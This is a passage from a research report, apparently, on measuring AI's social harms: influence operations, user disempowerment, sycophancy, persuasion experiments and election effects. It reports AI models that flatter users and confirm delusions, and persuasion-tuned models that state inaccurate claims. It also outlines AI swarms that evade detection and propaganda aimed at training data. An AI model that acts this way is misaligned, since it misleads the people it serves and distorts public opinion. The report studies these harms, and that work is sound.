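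A warning also achieves nothing if nobody has agreed what to do about it. The 2025 version of New York's reporting bill included a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, dropped the tax because people kept asking where the money would go and, she said, "We didn't have a clean enough answer." In September 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a federal bill that starts with the remedy. According to his press release, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), the companies that benefit most from AI would pay for a trust fund to support workers, jobseekers and communities. Such a fund could pay for the response in a scheme like the customer-service one, and the state reports could help show when to use it.

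Monitoring can also begin before a model reaches everyone. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer gradually gives more people access to a model so that society has time to adapt. Staged release would also help with measurement, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users could run the huge trials needed to detect very small effects. The developer could give the new model to 1.4 million users chosen at random, keep another 1.4 million on the old one, and agree with a regulator in advance on what difference between the groups would stop the release.

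Such a trial would combine a test of the model with monitoring of its effects. It would miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses the model, such as employers closing whole departments. A developer that waited for the results might also lose customers to a rival that didn't, so a rule requiring the trial would have to apply to both. The trial would not work for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because anyone could then use the model from the first day.

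## Harm from ordinary use and harm from malicious actors

A trial on millions of users would measure the extra harm regardless of who caused it, but many safeguards work by stopping particular people. Developers can look for malicious actors, ban their accounts and set thresholds for what a model could do in their hands, which makes sense if those actors cause most of the harm. But if most of the harm comes from ordinary people who like what the model gives them, a developer could catch every propagandist and still leave most of it in place.

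Google's manipulation threshold and OpenAI's investigations mainly concern misuse, so they would miss the case Li and colleagues describe, in which a user slowly comes to distrust everyone. They would also miss most of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk.

### Where the line falls

Malicious-actor harm occurs when someone knowingly uses a model to deceive or injure other people, for example by creating a fake newspaper. Ordinary-use harm occurs when users ask for help that they want and that the rules allow, and the result is bad for them or for society although nobody intended it. For example, an assistant might keep agreeing with a woman that her sister is plotting against her. Both examples are clear cases, but others are harder to classify.

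A political party that lawfully runs a chatbot under its own name to win votes is trying to change people's minds, just as it would be if it printed leaflets. Trying to persuade voters doesn't make the party a malicious actor, but deceiving them does, for example if the chatbot poses as an undecided neighbour or invents facts about a rival. A developer can still forbid the honest chatbot, but that is a decision about how politics should work rather than a way to catch wrongdoers.

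A company might also train its assistant to maximise the time people spend with it, which might make the assistant more flattering. This is ordinary-use harm because the users are willing and the company wants revenue. Although there is no user to block, a single company is responsible for the decision and could reverse it.

The last case is a developer whose model favours one political party. If the company's executives ordered the slant, they are the malicious actors, and their own misuse team is unlikely to report them. If the slant came from the training data, the harm comes from ordinary use. The model's answers could be identical either way, so a tester can measure their bias without knowing the cause. Knowing the cause helps more in choosing a remedy.

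### Influence operations in the companies' own reports

Much of the public evidence on malicious actors comes from AI companies, which ban accounts that break their rules and publish some of the cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that total includes scams and cyberattacks. *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, says OpenAI has studied 30 influence operations since early 2024.

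The cases OpenAI disclosed in 2026 vary a good deal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covers at least four covert influence operations. In one, ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports. The same user asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of operations. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

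Investigators often rate an influence operation's reach from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. An operation scores 1 if it stays within one community or platform, and 6 if it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*). None of the five operations that OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 scored above 2, but some of those disclosed in autumn 2026 scored higher. The ratings below come from Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

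| Operation | What it produced | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark", Russian, aimed at Latin America (OpenAI) | A fake think tank, forged emails and fake audio | 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iranian, articles (OpenAI) | Nearly 100 articles by seven invented journalists | 4 |
| "Bogus Bylines", comments (OpenAI) | Social media comments that got little engagement | 2 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned accounts (Anthropic) | Campaign plans, personas and posts in six languages | 3 |
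| One man's fake news for rural Bangladesh (Anthropic) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters (Anthropic) | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |

A campaign with seven invented journalists scored 4 because real outlets published their work, while one with a thousand fake accounts scored 2. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, among the campaigns OpenAI examined in October, those that placed stories in established media also appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

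Dark Clark got its high rating indirectly. Its operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After the story reached the Polish press, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors.

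The widest-reaching operation OpenAI had found might have done about as well without AI. OpenAI acknowledged that AI helped both groups write faster and more fluently, but said their methods largely resembled those used before generative AI. This supports the suspicion that the bottleneck in propaganda is getting people to read it. Testing how persuasive a model's articles are would have revealed little about either operation. A more useful test would be to give experienced editors pitches from unknown writers, some of whom had the model's help, and see whether those writers get more false stories accepted than the others.

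Google's findings support the same conclusion. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published in May, reports that influence operators from several countries used AI for research, writing and translation, but that Google hadn't found the resulting content in circulation and had seen no "breakthrough capabilities". Elsewhere, Google found videos in which a pro-Russian campaign seemed to have cloned real journalists' voices. These findings may already be dated, as *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a newer Google report on attackers, including influence operators, who are moving towards more autonomous uses of AI.

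### What the investigators can't see

Each company mostly sees what happens on its own service. An operator who runs an open model on his own computers leaves no record with these companies, and the operators who get caught may be the careless ones. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the Russians caught.

The companies also publish selected cases without saying how many operations they missed, so a rise in cases could just mean more investigators. Anthropic says its cases are not typical misuse. The operators also exaggerate their impact. Dark Clark's staff asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Anthropic couldn't verify the millions of views and likes that the Malaysian platform's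 dashboards recorded for one official's account. The companies have their own interests as well, since these reports make them look vigilant and no company wants to find that its product swung an election.

Another problem is that the Breakout Scale rates how far content spread, not whether anyone believed it. One politician's remark can raise an operation's score to 5 without changing any votes. The Bangladeshi operation scored 3 even though Anthropic found no evidence that its videos reached an audience beyond the channels that posted them.

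These reports are good evidence that states and contractors routinely use commercial models, and that the operations known to have spread most widely did so through real news outlets, but they are poor evidence of how much opinion changed. They would be more useful to an assessor if companies also published how many accounts they examined and how they chose the cases, and if outsiders could check the ratings.

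### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

The largest study of harm from ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic and two academic groups. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

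A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and any in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a delusion counts as severe potential to distort beliefs. The potential to distort actions is severe when the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

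Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), and severe potential to distort actions appeared in about 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Software made up about 40% of use, so an assessor who sampled conversations at random would spend a lot of effort on conversations that rarely contain such cases.

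In the conversations with potential to distort beliefs, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought far more often than it made things up, which it rarely did. The user then built on the agreement, and most of these conversations got worse as they went on. In one group of severe cases, Claude spent 30 to 50 exchanges or more agreeing that family members or intelligence services were persecuting the user. Testers therefore need long simulated conversations with a user who keeps pushing for agreement.

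To measure the trend, Sharma and colleagues used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps those for longer. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise was gradual, and the people giving ratings may have changed. Better models also fail less at simple tasks, so there may have been fewer complaints about such failures, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample. To get a reliable trend, a company would have to rate a fresh random sample of conversations every month.

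User ratings are also relevant to the company that optimises for engagement. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have acted on a false belief, but much lower when they seemed to have acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. An assessment that relied on user satisfaction would therefore tend to reward a model for confirming false beliefs. However, training on such ratings does not necessarily make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues tested an automated scorer of the kind that companies use in training, and choosing the responses it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering responses.

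### From a rate to a number of people

One in 6,000 sounds negligible, but AI companies have a great many users. Suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users who average five conversations each. At the rate for distorted actions, the number of severe conversations each week would be

1,200,000,000 × 5 ÷ 6,000 = 1,000,000.

The number of people harmed each week could be far smaller than the million conversations flagged. To continue with invented numbers, suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation for every real case. That leaves 500,000 real cases. If each person involved has ten such conversations a week, those cases come from 50,000 people. If four in five of them would have made the same decisions without the assistant, 10,000 people remain. The results for them might range from an awkward text message to the end of a marriage.

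Sharma and colleagues' checks on the classifier don't rule out errors of this size. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that measure, a moderate conversation rated as severe would count as a success.

The study also looked for signs that potential harm had actually occurred, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, and describes these figures as likely lower bounds because many people never come back to say what happened. Missed cases would make the figures too low, but the study has no comparison group, and someone who tells Claude about a conspiracy may have believed in it for years. The figures could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of what Claude caused. The rates also come from conversations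 with Claude, and an assistant used less for software and more for company would probably have higher ones.

OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance count users, which makes them easier to interpret in one respect. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports the company's estimate that 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. With 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people. The total over a year could be anywhere from 1.8 million, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 94 million, if they are different people each week. An assessor would need to follow individuals over time to know which figure is closer. Attachment is also not always harmful, since a lonely person might be better off with it.

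According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. As with Li and colleagues' isolated users, heavy use could have caused these outcomes or resulted from them. To find out which, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use ChatGPT, for example by giving some of them a daily limit.

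In October 2025, OpenAI said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses by 65–80% (OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025)). It also added emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests for new models, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework six months earlier, but it now began routinely testing for another diffuse harm, without calling it catastrophic. These tests measure how the model responds, which is a proxy for whether users become less dependent.

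### Flattery and sameness

Experiments can supply the comparison group that conversation records lack. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated it as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This is much better evidence of causation than Sharma and colleagues have, but the experiments measured what people said they would do after a short exchange, not whether any friendship ended.

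A developer could run much the same experiment before release without including a malicious actor in the design. It would need a few hundred volunteers, a flattering and a neutral version of the model, and a follow-up some weeks later to ask the volunteers whether they had made up with the other person.

A narrowing of ideas is harder to catch because each user may be better off. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were more like each other. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports a study in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about their own cultures. It found that AI suggestions pulled the Indian participants towards Western styles.

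An assessor who graded these texts one at a time would conclude that the AI had helped. To see the loss of variety, the assessor has to compare people's answers with each other, which is easy to do in an experiment. The assessor can give the same open question to 500 people with the model and 500 without, and measure how much the answers in each group vary. Less variety can be an improvement, as when everyone settles on the correct dose of a medicine, so the test should use questions on which reasonable people differ, such as how to spend a town's budget. It would also have to include several companies' models, because people who use different assistants might still end up with much the same ideas.

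## Personalisation, microtargeting and volume in AI persuasion

Whether a model misleads people in ordinary use or works for a propagandist, how much opinion it changes depends on more than how well it argues. It can also adapt its arguments to each person, direct different arguments to different groups, or produce far more of them than people could. Researchers often run these together, but each needs its own test. Suppose a council uses a model to win support for a new bus lane:

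- **Strength** is how far a message changes the mind of an average reader. A tester gives the council's leaflet to people chosen at random, gives others an unrelated leaflet, and compares their support for the bus lane afterwards.
- **Personalisation** means adapting a message to what the sender knows about the person who receives it. The model might rewrite the leaflet for a man who has asthma. The tester keeps the model and subject the same, and randomises whether the model sees facts about the reader.
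- **Microtargeting** means choosing which message goes to which narrow group, from a stock of messages. The council might have six leaflets and send parents the one about school journeys. The tester compares this with sending everyone the leaflet that works best overall.
- **Volume** is the quantity of messages, accounts or conversations that someone can produce at a given cost. The tester gives two teams the same budget, but gives only one of them the model, and counts what each team produces and how many people see it.

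Strength is the baseline, because the other three matter little if the message convinces nobody.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how strongly AI persuades people. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK took part, with 19 models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, a position on one of 707 political issues, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect, measured as the difference in final ratings between people who had these conversations and a control group that had no persuasive conversation, averaged 9.4 points.

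Talking helped. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

The researchers also tried to train models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a scoring model that predicted which reply would change a person's mind most. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. The table compares this method with the other changes they studied.

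| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Accuracy of the model's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing used to train the model | +1.59 | Higher, among models with the same later training |
| Choosing replies with the scoring model (open models) | +2.32 | 2.2 percentage points lower |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | 12.5 percentage points lower |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.29 | 62%, against 78% with other instructions (newer GPT-4o) |
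| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 | – |

Most of these gains seem to come from models stating more facts, or things that looked like facts. Changes that made a model more persuasive usually also increased the number of these claims, and each extra claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models whose later training was done by their developers. Telling a model to appeal to the person's moral values worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that instructions to manipulate made little difference on public policy.

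The more persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, people moved 15.9 points, and 29.7% of the model's claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0% across all conversations. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to make many claims runs short of true ones.

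These results make it harder to set a capability threshold. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so a rule based on size or computing power would not distinguish between them. The scoring model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A developer that tests such a model once and then publishes the weights has therefore measured only how persuasive it is without further tuning. A sensible test would include the tuning, prompt the model to use facts and evidence, and check whether its claims are true.

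### Against people who are trying hard

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that comparisons between models and human persuaders give widely varying results, largely because their contexts differ. For example, the humans can try harder in some comparisons than in others, and a model might look impressive merely because the humans had no reason to make an effort.

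In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid human persuaders for success and quiz takers for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. On each question, the persuader tried to steer the quiz taker towards either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. This fell to 62.4% when a human argued for wrong answers and 55.1% when Claude did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than the humans overall, but it was better at misleading people.

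Claude's lead also started at 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. Once a quiz taker had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). Human persuaders saw no such drop. So a tester who measures one exchange and multiplies by the number of exchanges could overstate the total effect, at least where people can tell that the model has misled them. Political claims are often harder to check than quiz answers, so people may be slower to notice that they have been misled.

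*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gave the humans better chances still. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions, again on a scale from 0 to 100. The human persuaders included:

- 132 ordinary people, who moved opinion by 4.7 points;
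- 87 top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, who moved it by 7.2;
- 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who moved it by 8.3;
- 19 professional canvassers, who moved it by 6.9.

The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them, and the best could win £1,000. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, still beat them by 4.6 points, and every other group by more. Next, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved only slightly, to 9.7 points.

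The AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage may therefore be smaller in speech, where the listener's pace limits both sides. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people largely could not tell which claims were false.

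In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect, and they detected no effect on a new donation. The experiments paid people to have long conversations with strangers. The results are strong evidence that leading models argue better than experts in text, but they don't show how often people would have such conversations unpaid, or whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

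### Does it help to know the reader?

Results on personalisation look contradictory. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that it helped, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is often cited for the same conclusion. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant benefit, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit.

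These studies mainly test personalisation, because the model writes a new message for each reader, though some of them use the word "microtargeting". In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested microtargeting in the narrower sense, by choosing among existing adverts.

| Study | What the sender used | Compared with | Format | Result |
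|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Non-personalised messages | Written message | More influence |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic details | GPT-4's generic messages | Written message | No significant difference |
| Argyle and colleagues | Details of the reader | A generic message | Written message | Not clearly better |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographic details | Human debaters without them | Live debate | Odds of greater agreement 81.2% higher |
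| Tappin and colleagues | Traits such as party, to choose an advert | The best single advert, or one picked at random | Advert | At least 70% more persuasive on average, mainly on one of two issues |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and, in some tests, nine other facts | The same models without them | Conversation | 0.43 points more |

Much of the disagreement comes from what is being compared. The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with access to personal details against humans without it, so it combines the effect of the details with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. (If a human debater had an even chance of increasing agreement, the chance for GPT-4 with the details would be about 64%.) Without the details, GPT-4 was not significantly better than the humans. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the figure as the gain from personalisation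 alone.

Some studies compare messages that suit the reader with messages that don't. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated ten real Facebook adverts, and their ratings depended on how well each advert matched their personality. This comparison can overstate what a campaign gains by matching, because the campaign could send everyone a good general message instead. Suppose introverts move 8 points after reading a message written for introverts and 4 after reading one written for extraverts. Matching appears to double the effect, but if a good general message also moves introverts 8 points, the campaign gains nothing by matching.

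That study also measured how persuasive the adverts seemed, which is different from whether they changed anyone's mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes, and cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing what they gave.

What the model knows about the reader could also matter, since age and party reveal little about why someone opposes a bus lane. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that other models or methods might do better, and say their result may be a "lower bound". The later experiments with 76,977 people gave models much more information, including people's own explanations of their views, and no method of personalisation added more than a point. But even the models without this information could adapt their arguments as they learned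 about people during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of knowing someone in advance.

An assessor should give most weight to studies that compare personalised messages with the same model's best general message, since a campaign would otherwise send the general one. In those comparisons, personalisation has added little so far. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that language models outperform humans in donation appeals across levels of personalisation, which also suggests that most of their persuasive strength comes from general ability. Microtargeting did better in Tappin and colleagues' study, but choosing messages by one trait worked as well as choosing by several, so a campaign would need little personal data to get the benefit.

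None of these studies tested an assistant that remembers months of someone's conversations and may know about their debts or their marriage. Testing one would be a much better way to examine the fear that AI will find each person's weak point. If such an assistant does gain an advantage, warning people may not remove it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on adverts matched to personality and found that the matched adverts still persuaded more.

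### Propaganda at twice the rate

Evidence on volume comes mostly from real campaigns. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly, a news site with ties to Russia, published before and after the site began using a language model. The site doubled its output, and its articles remained as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*.

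This is good evidence that propagandists can use AI to produce more articles without lowering their quality. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the whole increase, because the operators may also have changed other things at the same time, such as their budget. Doubling the number of articles also doesn't necessarily double the number of readers.

AI has also made influence operations cheap enough for many more firms to offer them, the head of investigations at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). *Beyond Speculation*, by Macko, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, found that machine-written text became more common in collections of real disinformation after ChatGPT's release.

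In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that coordination is the larger danger. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision, and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these accounts. Older networks of fake accounts were often detected because they posted the same text at the same time, which a swarm can avoid.

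Fake accounts would work by making an opinion look common. If 30 apparently unconnected members of a local group complain about a bus lane, a reader may reasonably take this as 30 pieces of evidence, but it is at most one if a single operator controls all the accounts. No single post has to be persuasive, so a test that shows volunteers one message at a time would miss the effect. A better test would show volunteers a whole discussion, vary the number of fake participants, and measure what the volunteers then believe and what they think other people believe.

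Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and say that platform design and public scepticism could reduce them. Their article also cites Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which gives a reason for doubt because 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues predict that AI can overcome some of the limits of operations run by people.

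### Is attention the real limit?

The operations that OpenAI exposed suggested that the bottleneck in propaganda may be getting people to read it, in which case extra volume would matter little. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made this case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). False stories are already plentiful and free, they argue, yet the average internet user reads very few. People who read a lot of them tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they can already find what they want. AI doesn't give people more time to read, so most of the extra material will go unread.

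Propagandists' behaviour suggests that attention is hard to get. Reader Supported News reports in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* that the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload makes fake content with free AI tools, then emails examples to hundreds of news and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate. A campaign with a ready audience would hardly need to ask fact-checkers for publicity. Simon and Altay (2025) add in *Don’t Panic (Yet)* that the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not appear. Even Hackenburg and colleagues, whose chatbots shifted opinion substantially in experiments, call attention a critical bottleneck outside them.

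The objection is strongest for articles and posts that have to compete for readers. It is weaker for chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week and sometimes ask about politics, so a developer whose model leans one way doesn't have to win their attention. Swarms might also avoid part of the problem by joining groups that people already read.

Some propaganda may reach people through language models even if few people read the original. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. They infer that the network mainly targets the software that collects text for training language models. If a model learns the network's false claims, it could repeat them in its answers. An assessor can check for this by asking models about stories that appear only on such sites.

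Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues consider the risks for Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026).

Attention is probably the main limit on ordinary propaganda, but AI could still lower the cost of getting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign pays £1 for writing and £9 for distribution for every 1,000 people it reaches. If AI made the writing free, the campaign could reach only 11% more people for the same money. If AI agents also halved the cost of distribution, by running accounts and joining discussions, it could reach 2.2 times as many people as it did originally. To measure that increase, a tester could have two teams, one with AI agents and one without, run campaigns on a platform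 whose users have agreed to take part, and compare how many people each team reaches per pound before moderators remove its accounts.

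## From small effects on individuals to effects on an election

Cheaper distribution matters only if the people a campaign reaches go on to vote differently. A simple formula scales up an individual-level effect from an experiment to an effect on an election:

votes gained = (electorate × share reached × change per person reached × share of the change that persists) − votes gained by opposing campaigns

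Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that a country has 10 million voters and a party's chatbot talks to 5% of them. The conversations raise support for the party by 3 percentage points, and 40% of that change lasts until the election. If no rival does the same, the party gains

10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 6,000 votes,

or 0.06% of the electorate. If all 6,000 people would otherwise have voted for the main rival, the gap between the two parties changes by 12,000 votes. The chatbot would therefore change the winner only if the party was about to lose by less than 0.12 percentage points. Few national elections are that close, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

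Doubling any of the multiplied terms doubles the party's gain, so the terms whose true values could be furthest from those in the illustration matter most. The table changes one term at a time, using rough guesses for the extremes.

| Term | Illustration | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 5% | 0.5%: 600 votes | 50%: 60,000 votes |
| Change per person | 3 points | 0.1 points: 200 votes | 10 points: 20,000 votes |
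| Share persisting | 40% | 15%: 2,250 votes | 100%: 15,000 votes |
| Opposing campaigns | None | Equally effective: 0 votes | None: 6,000 votes |

Reach and the effect per person each change the result by a factor of 100, while persistence changes it by a factor of about seven. An equally effective opponent cancels the gain.

Many experiments use a 0–100 scale, and an average move of 3 points on it doesn't mean that 3 people in 100 changed their vote. Everyone might have moved from 80 to 83 and still vote as before. Asking people how they intend to vote is a better guide, though they don't always vote as they say they will.

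### Conversations about candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports the main experiments on AI and candidate choice. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants gave ratings before and after talking to a chatbot, but here the chatbot argued for a randomly chosen candidate. The results below come from *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), except those for the ballot measure. For that experiment, the sample size comes from *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* (Scientific American) and the effect from *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

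| Vote | Participants | Change on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | About 2,300 | Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris; likely Harris voters moved 1.51 towards Trump |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points among opposition voters |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points among opposition voters |
| Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics | About 500 | 10 points or more |

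Chatbots had much less effect on people who already supported the candidate the chatbot was promoting. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that roughly one respondent in 10 in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Voting intention is a closer measure of votes than the 100-point scale, but some of these respondents may only have moved from one candidate to undecided, which helps the other candidate half as much as a switch.

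Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments on policy issues, about half remained after a month. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after roughly ten months. The illustration's figure of 40% is therefore reasonable for a conversation a few weeks before the vote, but too low for one the night before.

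In Poland's 2025 presidential election, Karol Nawrocki beat Rafał Trzaskowski by about 370,000 votes out of nearly 21 million, so about 185,000 Nawrocki voters would have had to switch to Trzaskowski to reverse the result. If a chatbot changed the vote of one in ten Nawrocki supporters it talked to, and a third of those changes lasted, it would have needed to talk to over 5.5 million of them, more than half of everyone who voted for him. If every change lasted, 1.85 million would have been enough. A campaign would struggle to arrange even that many conversations, but an assistant that millions of people already use might be able to reach that number.

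### Why ordinary campaigning does so little

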